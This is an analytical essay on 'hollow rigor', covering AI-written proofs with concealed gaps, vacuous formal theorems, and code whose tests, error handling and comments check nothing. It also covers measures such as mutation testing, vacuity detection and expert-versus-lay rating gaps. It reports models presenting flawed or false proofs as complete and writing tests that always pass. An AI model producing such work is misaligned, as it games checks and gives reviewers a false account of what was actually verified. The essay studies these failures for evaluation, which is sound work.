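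## Proofs that look rigorous and prove nothing

A proof comes with a stated theorem, so a competent judge can check whether the argument establishes it. A proof has hollow rigor when it lacks an argument at a point where the theorem needs one, but reads as though the argument were there. All its other lines may be correct. The gap often takes one of five forms:

| Form | Example | What is missing |
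|---|---|---|
| Restating the goal | "The terms must accumulate, so some subsequence converges." | A reason why they accumulate |
| Circular argument | "The square root of 2 is irrational because its decimals never repeat." | A reason for the decimals not repeating that doesn't assume irrationality |
| Inapplicable lemma | "Continuous functions have a maximum, so 1/*x* has one between 0 and 1." | A check of the lemma's conditions, which fail because the interval excludes 0 |
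| "Clearly" at the hard step | "The remaining sum is clearly small." | An estimate of the sum |
| Generalizing from cases | "*n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it is always prime." | An argument for every *n* (it fails at 40, where the value is 41²) |

*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found proofs by example, circular arguments and invented theorems among the recurring faults in olympiad solutions by models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Stronger models still leave gaps. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions are unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees in the second round often saw solutions that worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but gave the hardest step only a phrase like "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that do not contain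 the claimed results.

### Honest errors and expert omissions

*Brains vs. Bytes* also lists calculation mistakes, but these are honest errors. A reader can point to the wrong step and perhaps correct it, whereas a hollow proof has no definite step to correct.

Experts also leave out steps legitimately. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts graded university-level proofs with a rubric that allows implicit steps if a specialist would find them trivial. In complex analysis, the experts often accepted standard integrals without full derivations. Two of the models that graded the same proofs, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4, scored them about 0.15 lower than the experts did on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because they penalized those omissions.

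To tell a legitimate omission from a gap, a researcher can ask another specialist to supply the missing part. If the specialist can do so quickly with routine work, the omission was probably legitimate. But the missing part must also be small compared with the theorem, which it was not in the invented proof about bounded sequences.

### A false proof, line by line

This invented proof is about sequences whose consecutive terms get closer together. In a Cauchy sequence, for any chosen distance, all the terms from some point on stay within that distance of one another.

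> Claim. If the gaps between consecutive terms of a sequence of real numbers shrink to zero, the sequence converges.
>
> 1. Choose any ε > 0. Since the gaps shrink to zero, there is an *N* such that every gap after the *N*th term is less than ε.
>
> 2. The distance between any two terms after the *N*th is at most the sum of the gaps between them.
>
> 3. Each of those gaps is less than ε, so their sum is clearly as small as we like, and the sequence is a Cauchy sequence.
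>
> 4. Every Cauchy sequence of real numbers converges.
>
> Therefore the sequence converges.

The claim is false. In the sequence 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, ..., the gaps between terms (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) shrink to zero, but the terms eventually exceed any number.

One way to find the lines the argument depends on is to delete each in turn, take the others as true, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

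| Line | Correct? | Does the conclusion follow without it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No |

The argument depends on lines 3 and 4. The author may cite line 4 because it is a standard theorem, but line 3 needs support from lines 1 and 2. Repeating the test with line 3 as the conclusion shows that they do not support it. A sum of *k* gaps, each less than ε, is only certain to be less than *k*ε, and *k* can be as large as we like.

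The second round of the test is needed because lines 1 and 2 would look unnecessary even in a sound proof if the judge took line 3 as true. Suppose the claim required each gap to be at most half the one before it. The sum in line 3 would then be less than ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + ..., which is 2ε, and the proof would work. Deleting line 1 or line 2 would now leave line 3 unsupported.

The invented proof contains no calculation, which distinguishes it from an honest error. Someone who misread the claim as requiring the gaps to halve, and then did that calculation, would have proved a different theorem.

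Three of the four lines are correct, so a judge who counts lines would find only 25% of the proof wrong. But the proof establishes nothing, so the whole proof is a better unit to score than the line.

### What mathematicians find when they grade proofs

Models' proofs have improved quickly. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested how well 11 models could write full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the best model available before the contest scored just below 5%. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected more than 5,000 proofs with human grades, partly to find out how often a correct final answer comes with a correct proof. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena. Three models graded the solutions to the six problems, and people then reviewed every solution.

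MathArena also gives models problems that need only a final answer, and asks them to prove false statements. To make these, its researchers altered 87 claims from the abstracts of recent papers. A model passes if it recognizes that the statement is false or admits that it cannot prove it. The last column here is the share that each model failed:

| Model | Final answers | Olympiad proofs | False statements "proved" |
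|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 95.5% |

A model's final-answer score is a poor guide to the quality of its proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points worse on proofs. The first two columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of correct answers with invalid proofs. The last column is more direct evidence of proofs that only look rigorous, since any proof of a false statement must contain an error. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove 62% of the false statements.

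For QEDBENCH, Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs. Five models had written the proofs for 272 problems. The possible grades were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, where 0.25 meant a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 meant that only the explanation needed work. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. If 0.9 or more counts as a pass, 67.7% of the proofs passed.

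Many other proofs got 0.75 because they looked sound but contained a subtle, fatal gap. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that training models only on whether a proof passes may reinforce such "hallucinated rigor". One failed proof completed an induction by treating a graph as finite without justification. Another relied on the correspondence it had to construct. The strongest model grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs the experts failed.

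Pass rates also varied greatly within mathematics. All of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about ordinary differential equations passed, but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics did. A single rate for "mathematics" therefore depends heavily on the mix of topics.

Experts do not always agree on a proof's grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors into 48 olympiad solutions and had two experts grade each from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. Agreement may be lower on research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took about 30 solutions from First Proof's second round and kept only those on which the referees agreed, which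 left fewer than 20.

### Current results on research problems

First Proof's three rounds used different problems and rules, so their scores are not strictly comparable. In February 2026, models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In June, at least one of four systems earned a passing grade on seven of ten new problems. In October, thirty experts graded five systems on another ten, and First Proof (2026) reported that the best system solved nine.

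The October referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that incorrect proofs could lose points, but a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. This gave systems an incentive not to present flawed proofs as complete.

| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
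| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but also submitted fewer incorrect proofs, an advantage that a ranking by correct solutions does not measure.

First Proof scored the writing separately. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, even though nearly all its proofs were correct. A proof can be hard to read without being hollow. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is another example. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

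Models now prove major open theorems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of papers on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of the problems. One result rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in an entire strip where nobody had been able to do so before. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had a machine-checked proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

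### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, barring a bug in the kernel. Lean's September 2026 release fixed three such bugs. The kernel rejects proofs with any of the five kinds of gap, because writing "clearly" does not justify a step in Lean.

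The kernel checks only the formal statement, however, and that may not match the theorem an author describes in words. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found translations that left out a necessary condition, dropped half of the question, or used the wrong kind of number. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers. Other statements have hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, as in this invented theorem:

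```lean
theorem remarkable (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the hypothesis `h` requires a natural number below zero. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and never applies.

Contradictions in real statements can be much harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals whose Lean version passed a check for faithfulness, even though its hypotheses contradicted one another. The paper detects this with a version of the substitution test that a computer can run. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with an unrelated one, and if the same proof still works, the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

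Hypotheses can also come from other papers. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) assumes several published results, so its main theorems would be vacuous if any of those results were false as formalized. The researchers had an AI agent spend hours trying to derive more than they thought possible or to refute one of the published results. They report one incorrect published statement and one mistranslation.

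How often formal statements are found to misstate the original theorem depends on the material and on how carefully people check. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people had formalized and reviewed all 50, AI models found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements (22%). For seven more, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

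Automatic checks usually find fewer faults because they look only for certain kinds. *Lean-GAP* (2026) searched for patterns that suggest an empty or incomplete statement, and flagged between 0.6% and 4.6% of the algebra statements that five models formalized. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checks on about 10,000 statements and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm. Half were in a single dataset whose files contained axioms, which can let a prover assume what it has to prove. The 10,000 include several versions of the same test sets, so 398 in 10,000 is not a reliable error rate.

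*ProofPatch* (2026) measures how much such checks miss. When its strictest checks flagged a statement, they were right 96% of the time, but its checks caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, so someone had to compare them with the original theorem to catch them.

Translating a written proof into Lean can hide a fault in it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). One major cause was that the system sometimes fixed a student's mistake to make the code run. A judge who saw only the Lean version could then credit the student with an argument the student never gave.

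OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a similar mismatch. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions than the corresponding results in OpenAI's paper, so the code does not certify the written argument. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The written proof therefore still needs a human check, even if the code proves the theorem.

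### A hollow rate for proofs

To calculate a hollow rate, a researcher can put each response to a request for a proof into one of five groups:

| Group | Response |
|---|---|
| *V* | A valid proof of a substantial statement |
| *E* | An invalid proof with a definite mistake |
| *G* | An invalid proof with a gap that reads like an argument |
| *T* | A valid proof of a trivial or vacuous statement, presented as substantial |
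| *A* | No proof, or an openly partial one |

If a proof has both a mistake and a gap, it belongs in *G* when correcting the mistake would leave the gap. A response also has to seem rigorous to readers who do not check it, compared with competent proofs, before it can count in *G* or *T*. With *N* responses in total,

hollow rigor rate = *G* / *N*

strict hollow rate = *T* / *N*

Suppose that of 200 responses, 130 are in *V*, 24 in *E*, 30 in *G*, 6 in *T* and 10 in *A*. The hollow rigor rate is 15%, and the strict hollow rate is 3%.

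The strict rate is the closest match for pseudo-profundity in prose. A proof in *T* is correct but delivers little, much like advice that is true by definition. A proof in *G* is also wrong, because its conclusion does not follow. The paragraph on the self cannot fail in that way because it isn't presented as a derivation, although a philosophical argument with premises and a conclusion can. Comparing the combined rate of 18% with a rate for philosophical prose would therefore count a failure that much of the prose cannot have. The hollow rigor rate is better compared with rates for code, or for philosophy that argues step by step.

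The grading studies do not report *G* and *T* separately. Their failure rates include honest errors, so they give only a rough upper limit on *G*. For the October problems, that limit is 10% for ProofCouncil and 30% for GPT-6 Astra. Each attempted ten problems, so a single proof changes the rate by 10 points. The studies provide almost no evidence about *T*, because the examiners chose the theorems. Trivial or vacuous statements are more likely when a model chooses its own theorem or writes its own formal version. A study of the strict rate should therefore include such tasks and have someone check the statement as well as the proof.

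## Code that looks thorough and does little

Hollow rigor in code is usually in the tests, error handling and comments, which ordinary use never exercises. Anyone can see whether a program normally gives the right answer, but readers tend to take these other parts on trust, and they matter when something goes wrong. This invented currency converter, which uses a fixed table of exchange rates called `RATES`, has five common faults.

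```python
class RateSource:
    def get(self, currency):
        return RATES[currency]

def to_euros(amount, currency):
    """Convert to euros, using the latest available rate."""
    try:
        rate = RateSource().get(currency)
    except Exception:
        rate = 1.0
    if rate is None:
        raise ValueError("No rate for this currency")
    return amount * rate

def test_to_euros():
    assert to_euros(10, "USD") == to_euros(10, "USD")
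```

The test cannot fail, because it compares a result with itself. The error handling hides errors, so if the table has no rate for the yen, 10,000 yen become 10,000 euros without any warning. `RateSource` is an abstraction layer with one use, and it does only what `RATES[currency]` would do alone. The check for `None` is a dead branch, since `rate` is always a number by then. The comment under the function's name describes the rate as the latest, but the table never changes.

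Most of these apparent faults can be justified in some programs. A programmer may add a layer because a second source of rates is due next month, and a weather app can reasonably show yesterday's forecast if it can't download today's. So a judge needs to see the rest of the project, not just the function.

### Full coverage and almost no checking

Tests are the easiest of these parts to measure. Here is a ten-line function that prices a parcel, with three tests:

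```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    """Return the cost in euros of sending a parcel."""
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("Weight must be positive")
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost

def test_standard():
    assert shipping_cost(4, False) is not None

def test_heavy_express():
    assert shipping_cost(15, True) is not None

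def test_invalid_weight():
    try:
        shipping_cost(-1, False)
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

Coverage is the share of a program that its tests execute. These tests run every line and take every branch both ways, so coverage is 100%. But the first two pass with any price, even a negative one, and the third passes whether or not the function rejects a negative weight.

Mutation testing exposes this by breaking the program on purpose:

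1. Run the tests on the original program, and continue only if they all pass.
2. Make a copy with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, it has survived.
4. Repeat this for every change that the chosen rules allow.
5. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input.

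mutation score = killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants

Four rules are enough for the parcel function: shift the boundary of a comparison (`<=` to `<`), reverse a condition, swap an arithmetic operator for its opposite, and add 1 to a number. They produce 15 mutants, one of which is equivalent to the original function, because changing `weight > 10` to `weight >= 10` only affects parcels of exactly 10 kg, whose surcharge is zero either way. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tests keep the same inputs but check for the correct results, which are 5 euros, 30 euros and an error.

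| Original code | Non-equivalent mutants | Killed by the tests above | Killed by tests of exact results |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weight <= 0` | `< 0`, `> 0`, `<= 1` | 1 | 1 |
| `cost = 5` | `cost = 6` | 0 | 1 |
| `weight > 10` | `<= 10`, `> 11` | 0 | 1 |
| `cost + 2 * (weight - 10)` | three changed operators, two changed numbers | 0 | 5 |
| `if express` | `if not express` | 0 | 1 |
| `cost * 2` | `cost / 2`, `cost * 3` | 0 | 2 |
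| Mutation score | 14 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |

The original tests kill only the mutant that rejects every positive weight, because it crashes them. Both sets of tests have 100% coverage.

The score depends on its definition and on which mutants the rules produce. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) divides by all mutants, including equivalent ones, so even perfect tests of the parcel function would score 14 of 15. Removing equivalent mutants takes judgment, since no algorithm can identify them in every program.

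*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists among its limitations equivalent mutants and the lack of independence between mutants. In the parcel example, the requirement that a 15 kg express parcel cost 30 euros kills all 11 mutants in the last column, so one line can account for a 72-point difference between two sets of tests.

### How well the scores predict real bugs

According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage is only loosely related to how many faults a set of tests catches when the number of tests is held constant. The tests they studied predate language models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had a known bug and a corrected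 version, and a test counted as detecting the bug if it passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, models with higher average mutation scores also detected more real bugs, with a correlation of .86 across 13 model settings. Average branch coverage correlated equally strongly with bug detection. But both relationships were weak when Zhao and colleagues compared different samples of tests by the same model. The scores are therefore better evidence of which model writes stronger tests than of which tests by a single model are hollow.

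When the models saw the faulty code, coverage was no longer useful even for ranking them. One faulty method was supposed to compare the contents of two texts, but returned "false" when they were stored in different formats. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the answer "false". Such a test can kill many mutants because it checks for exactly what the program already does. A mutation score therefore needs a separate check that the expected results are right.

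### Vacuity detection

Engineers met a similar problem in model checking, where a program examines every possible run of a system, such as a chip design, to see whether a specification always holds. The example in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, is "every request is eventually followed by a grant":

AG(req → AF grant)

AG means "at every point in every run", and AF means "eventually, however the run continues". If a design fault prevents requests from ever occurring, the specification holds vacuously, even if the part that should issue grants is missing. The theorem about a natural number below zero held in Lean in the same way.

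Beer and colleagues devised an efficient way to detect when a specification holds vacuously, for a limited class of specifications, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more expressive ones. The method replaces a part of the formula, called a subformula, and checks whether the formula's truth value can change. If the specification holds whatever replaces the subformula, it holds vacuously. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe such specifications as ones that can be strengthened and still hold.

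There is no need to try every replacement. The most demanding substitute for "grant" is "false", which never happens:

AG(req → AF false)

Suppose a model checker confirms that a system meets the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant." The system would also meet it if no request ever occurred, in which case the specification holds vacuously. An engineer can test for this by having the checker verify the claim that no request ever occurs. If the claim fails, the checker produces a run that contains a request. Since the original specification holds, a grant must follow in that run, which gives the engineer a concrete example of the system working.

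The same replacement works on ordinary tests:

```python
def test_results_are_in_stock():
    for item in search("lamp"):
        assert item.in_stock
```

If the search returns an empty list, the loop never runs and the test passes. Replacing `item.in_stock` with `False` reveals the fault, because the test still passes. The same change would make the first two parcel tests fail, so vacuity detection would not flag them. Their assertions run but check almost nothing, and showing that requires mutation testing.

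Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every case of vacuity in real designs as a problem. For instance, a chip may have an optional port that one customer leaves unconnected, so no request will ever arrive there.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A software project's maintainers review each proposed change, or pull request, and merge the ones they accept. When deciding, they consider faults that tests miss, including needless layers of abstraction and misleading comments.

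METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with an automatic grader's. METR, which evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. A solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

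The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's (35 points without it), and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

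If all 47 human changes were sound, the maintainers correctly accepted just 68% of them. But some of the rejections may have been justified, because a project's standards can rise over time. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones needed only small corrections. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

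The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or poor code quality. METR told them to ignore missing tests because it had not asked the models to write proper ones. Its figures therefore don't measure how often models write worthless tests.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, does check them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into explicit criteria. A solution scores zero if it has any "blocker", a fault that would stop a merge. One check runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code and requires them to fail. This is mutation testing with the real bug as the only mutant. Each task's author also looks for loopholes in the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately lazy or incorrect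 solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and draws on 55% more projects. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. These are the scores of five of the models at release:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
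| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The gap between the first and last models grew from 10 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell behind Grok 4.7. Stricter criteria could explain this, but the tasks also became larger and more varied, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of thoroughness.

A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the solutions cleared every blocker to merging. The share may be higher, because those solutions still lose points for lesser faults. A zero can have causes other than a failed blocker. In version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run also scored zero if it made unfair use of the internet, for example by looking up the solution.

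### When the tests are wrong

Automatic tests also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them. For 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so valid solutions that used another name failed. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

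The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 problems because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. METR found far fewer mistaken rejections. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because weaker models mostly fail when their code is wrong, but as models improve, flawed tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

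OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew its advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and a separate process identified 200, with AI agents investigating and a researcher making the final decision. The engineers' judgments overlapped with this process in 74% of cases for the types of fault it flagged. The engineers said more than twice as often that a task's main problem was tests that let incomplete solutions pass (9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1%), which is the fault that would hide hollow code.

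### Hollow or merely bloated

Pseudo-profound prose and hollow code both look like the result of work that nobody did. A full set of passing tests suggests that someone considered how the program could fail, just as a solemn philosophical sentence suggests that someone worked out a thought. But while a hollow paragraph can only affect its readers, code also runs, whatever its readers believe about it, and bloated code can run well.

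Code therefore shouldn't count as hollow just because it is needlessly long. A workable rule is to count a part as hollow if it suggests a check, safeguard or behavior that the program lacks. In the currency converter, the test, the fallback rate and the comment are all hollow by this rule. So is the dead branch, because a reader would conclude that an unknown currency causes an error. `RateSource` is only bloat, since deleting it and reading the table directly would change nothing for a user.

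Maintainers reject code for many reasons. In one of the tasks that Lu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 failed a blocker although its code printed the right warnings. It had sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the rest directly to the same output, which would cause trouble if someone later changed the function. This is a real defect, but it doesn't make the code hollow. To get a hollow rate from a merge study, a researcher would have to sort the rejections again. If maintainers turned down 50 of 100 changes, 20 for style, 18 for ordinary bugs and 12 for safeguards that do nothing, the hollow rate would be 12%.

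## The gap between expert and lay ratings

Maintainers and referees can check work that most readers have to take on trust. If a text impresses people who cannot check it but not people who can, it probably seems better than it is. The difference between lay and expert ratings might therefore serve as an index of pseudo-profundity, with lay ratings standing in for apparent depth and expert ratings for delivered content. This would make fields easier to compare, because the experts in each field would apply their own standards and nobody would have to define content separately for a proof and a piece of advice.

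### The simple gap and its correction

The simplest version subtracts one average rating from the other. Here "model" stands for texts by a language model:

simple gap = lay(model) − expert(model)

The trouble is that experts in some fields give low marks to everything. To correct for this, both groups also rate reference texts, which are competent human work from the same field:

corrected gap = [lay(model) − lay(reference)] − [expert(model) − expert(reference)]

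Suppose readers rate texts from 1 to 7 in two fields, with these invented averages:

| | Philosophy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, model texts | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Lay readers, reference texts | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Experts, model texts | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Experts, reference texts | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Simple gap | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Corrected gap | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Philosophy has a larger simple gap between expert and lay ratings than mathematics, but all 1.8 points come from the philosophers' harshness. They rate human work just as low as the model's, so the correction removes the gap. The mathematicians rate the model's proofs a full point below human ones, while lay readers slightly prefer the model's, so a gap remains in mathematics after the correction.

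The correction works only if harsh experts take the same number of points off every text. Otherwise the gap has the weakness that Higham and colleagues found in other rating differences. If experts use twice as much of the scale as lay readers, they will rate a model's text two points below the reference text when lay readers rate it one point below. The corrected gap is then one point, even though both groups have the same opinion. Asking readers to choose between the two texts avoids this problem. The corrected gap becomes the share of lay readers who choose the model's text minus the share of experts who do.

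The correction also makes the gap estimate less precise. If each of the four averages comes from a separate group of people, a corrected gap needs about four times as many ratings in total as a simple gap to reach the same margin of error.

### Adding empty technical material

Several experiments have added something worthless to a text to see which readers it impresses. These experiments are well suited to measuring the corrected gap, because the version without the addition is an almost perfect reference text.

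In the best-known study, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one, that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

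*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the original experiment, which tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of the good ones. A circular explanation with an irrelevant brain scan added would therefore have a positive corrected gap.

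Väth and colleagues then ran their own preregistered version online, with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from those without a high-school diploma to neuroscience researchers and lecturers. Again, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. But expertise did not significantly widen the difference between ratings of good and circular explanations. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

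Other experts have done better at telling good explanations from bad ones. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. According to Väth and colleagues, its expert participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66.

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found the effect to be mild but highly significant among laypeople. They also cite several studies, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, as evidence that the extra length alone does not cause it. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, extend the effect beyond neuroscience to other sciences, where an explanation in biology might mention irrelevant chemistry. However, in *The Effects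 of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered studies that found no general effect of such jargon on credibility.

The choice of passages may explain some of this inconsistency. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations. Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise in which, over many years, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of a single finding. In that exercise, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the circular one's. The results varied greatly from year to year, and the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. A gap between expert and lay ratings based on a few passages and one class of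 students could easily be in the wrong direction.

### Meaningless mathematics

In a similar experiment, reported in *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing in a foraging community and the other about job seekers with criminal records. One of the two, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which contained an equation whose symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

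The last column shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it:

| Area of degree | People | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

If the first group are the experts and the third are the lay readers, the corrected gap is 7.9 points out of 100, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 6 points. Eriksson also counts medicine among the areas without an effect, but 16 people are too few to show that, because their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 12.

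Most of these "lay readers" were educated people used to reading research. Those who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. General academic experience evidently didn't protect them, so a study of pseudo-profundity needs experts who can check the particular kind of content they rate, and should count a historian rating proofs as a lay reader.

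Eriksson cautions that training may not be the cause, since people with mathematical degrees may differ from the others in other ways. He did not test whether more training would reduce the effect. He also mentions the more general possibility that people tend to admire what they do not understand, which Dan Sperber calls the "guru effect".

### Trained writers and machine prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of expert and lay readers, and it concerns literary style. The researchers asked 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative-writing programs, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave three language models from 2024 the same instructions. In a second condition, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each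 of 30 living authors.

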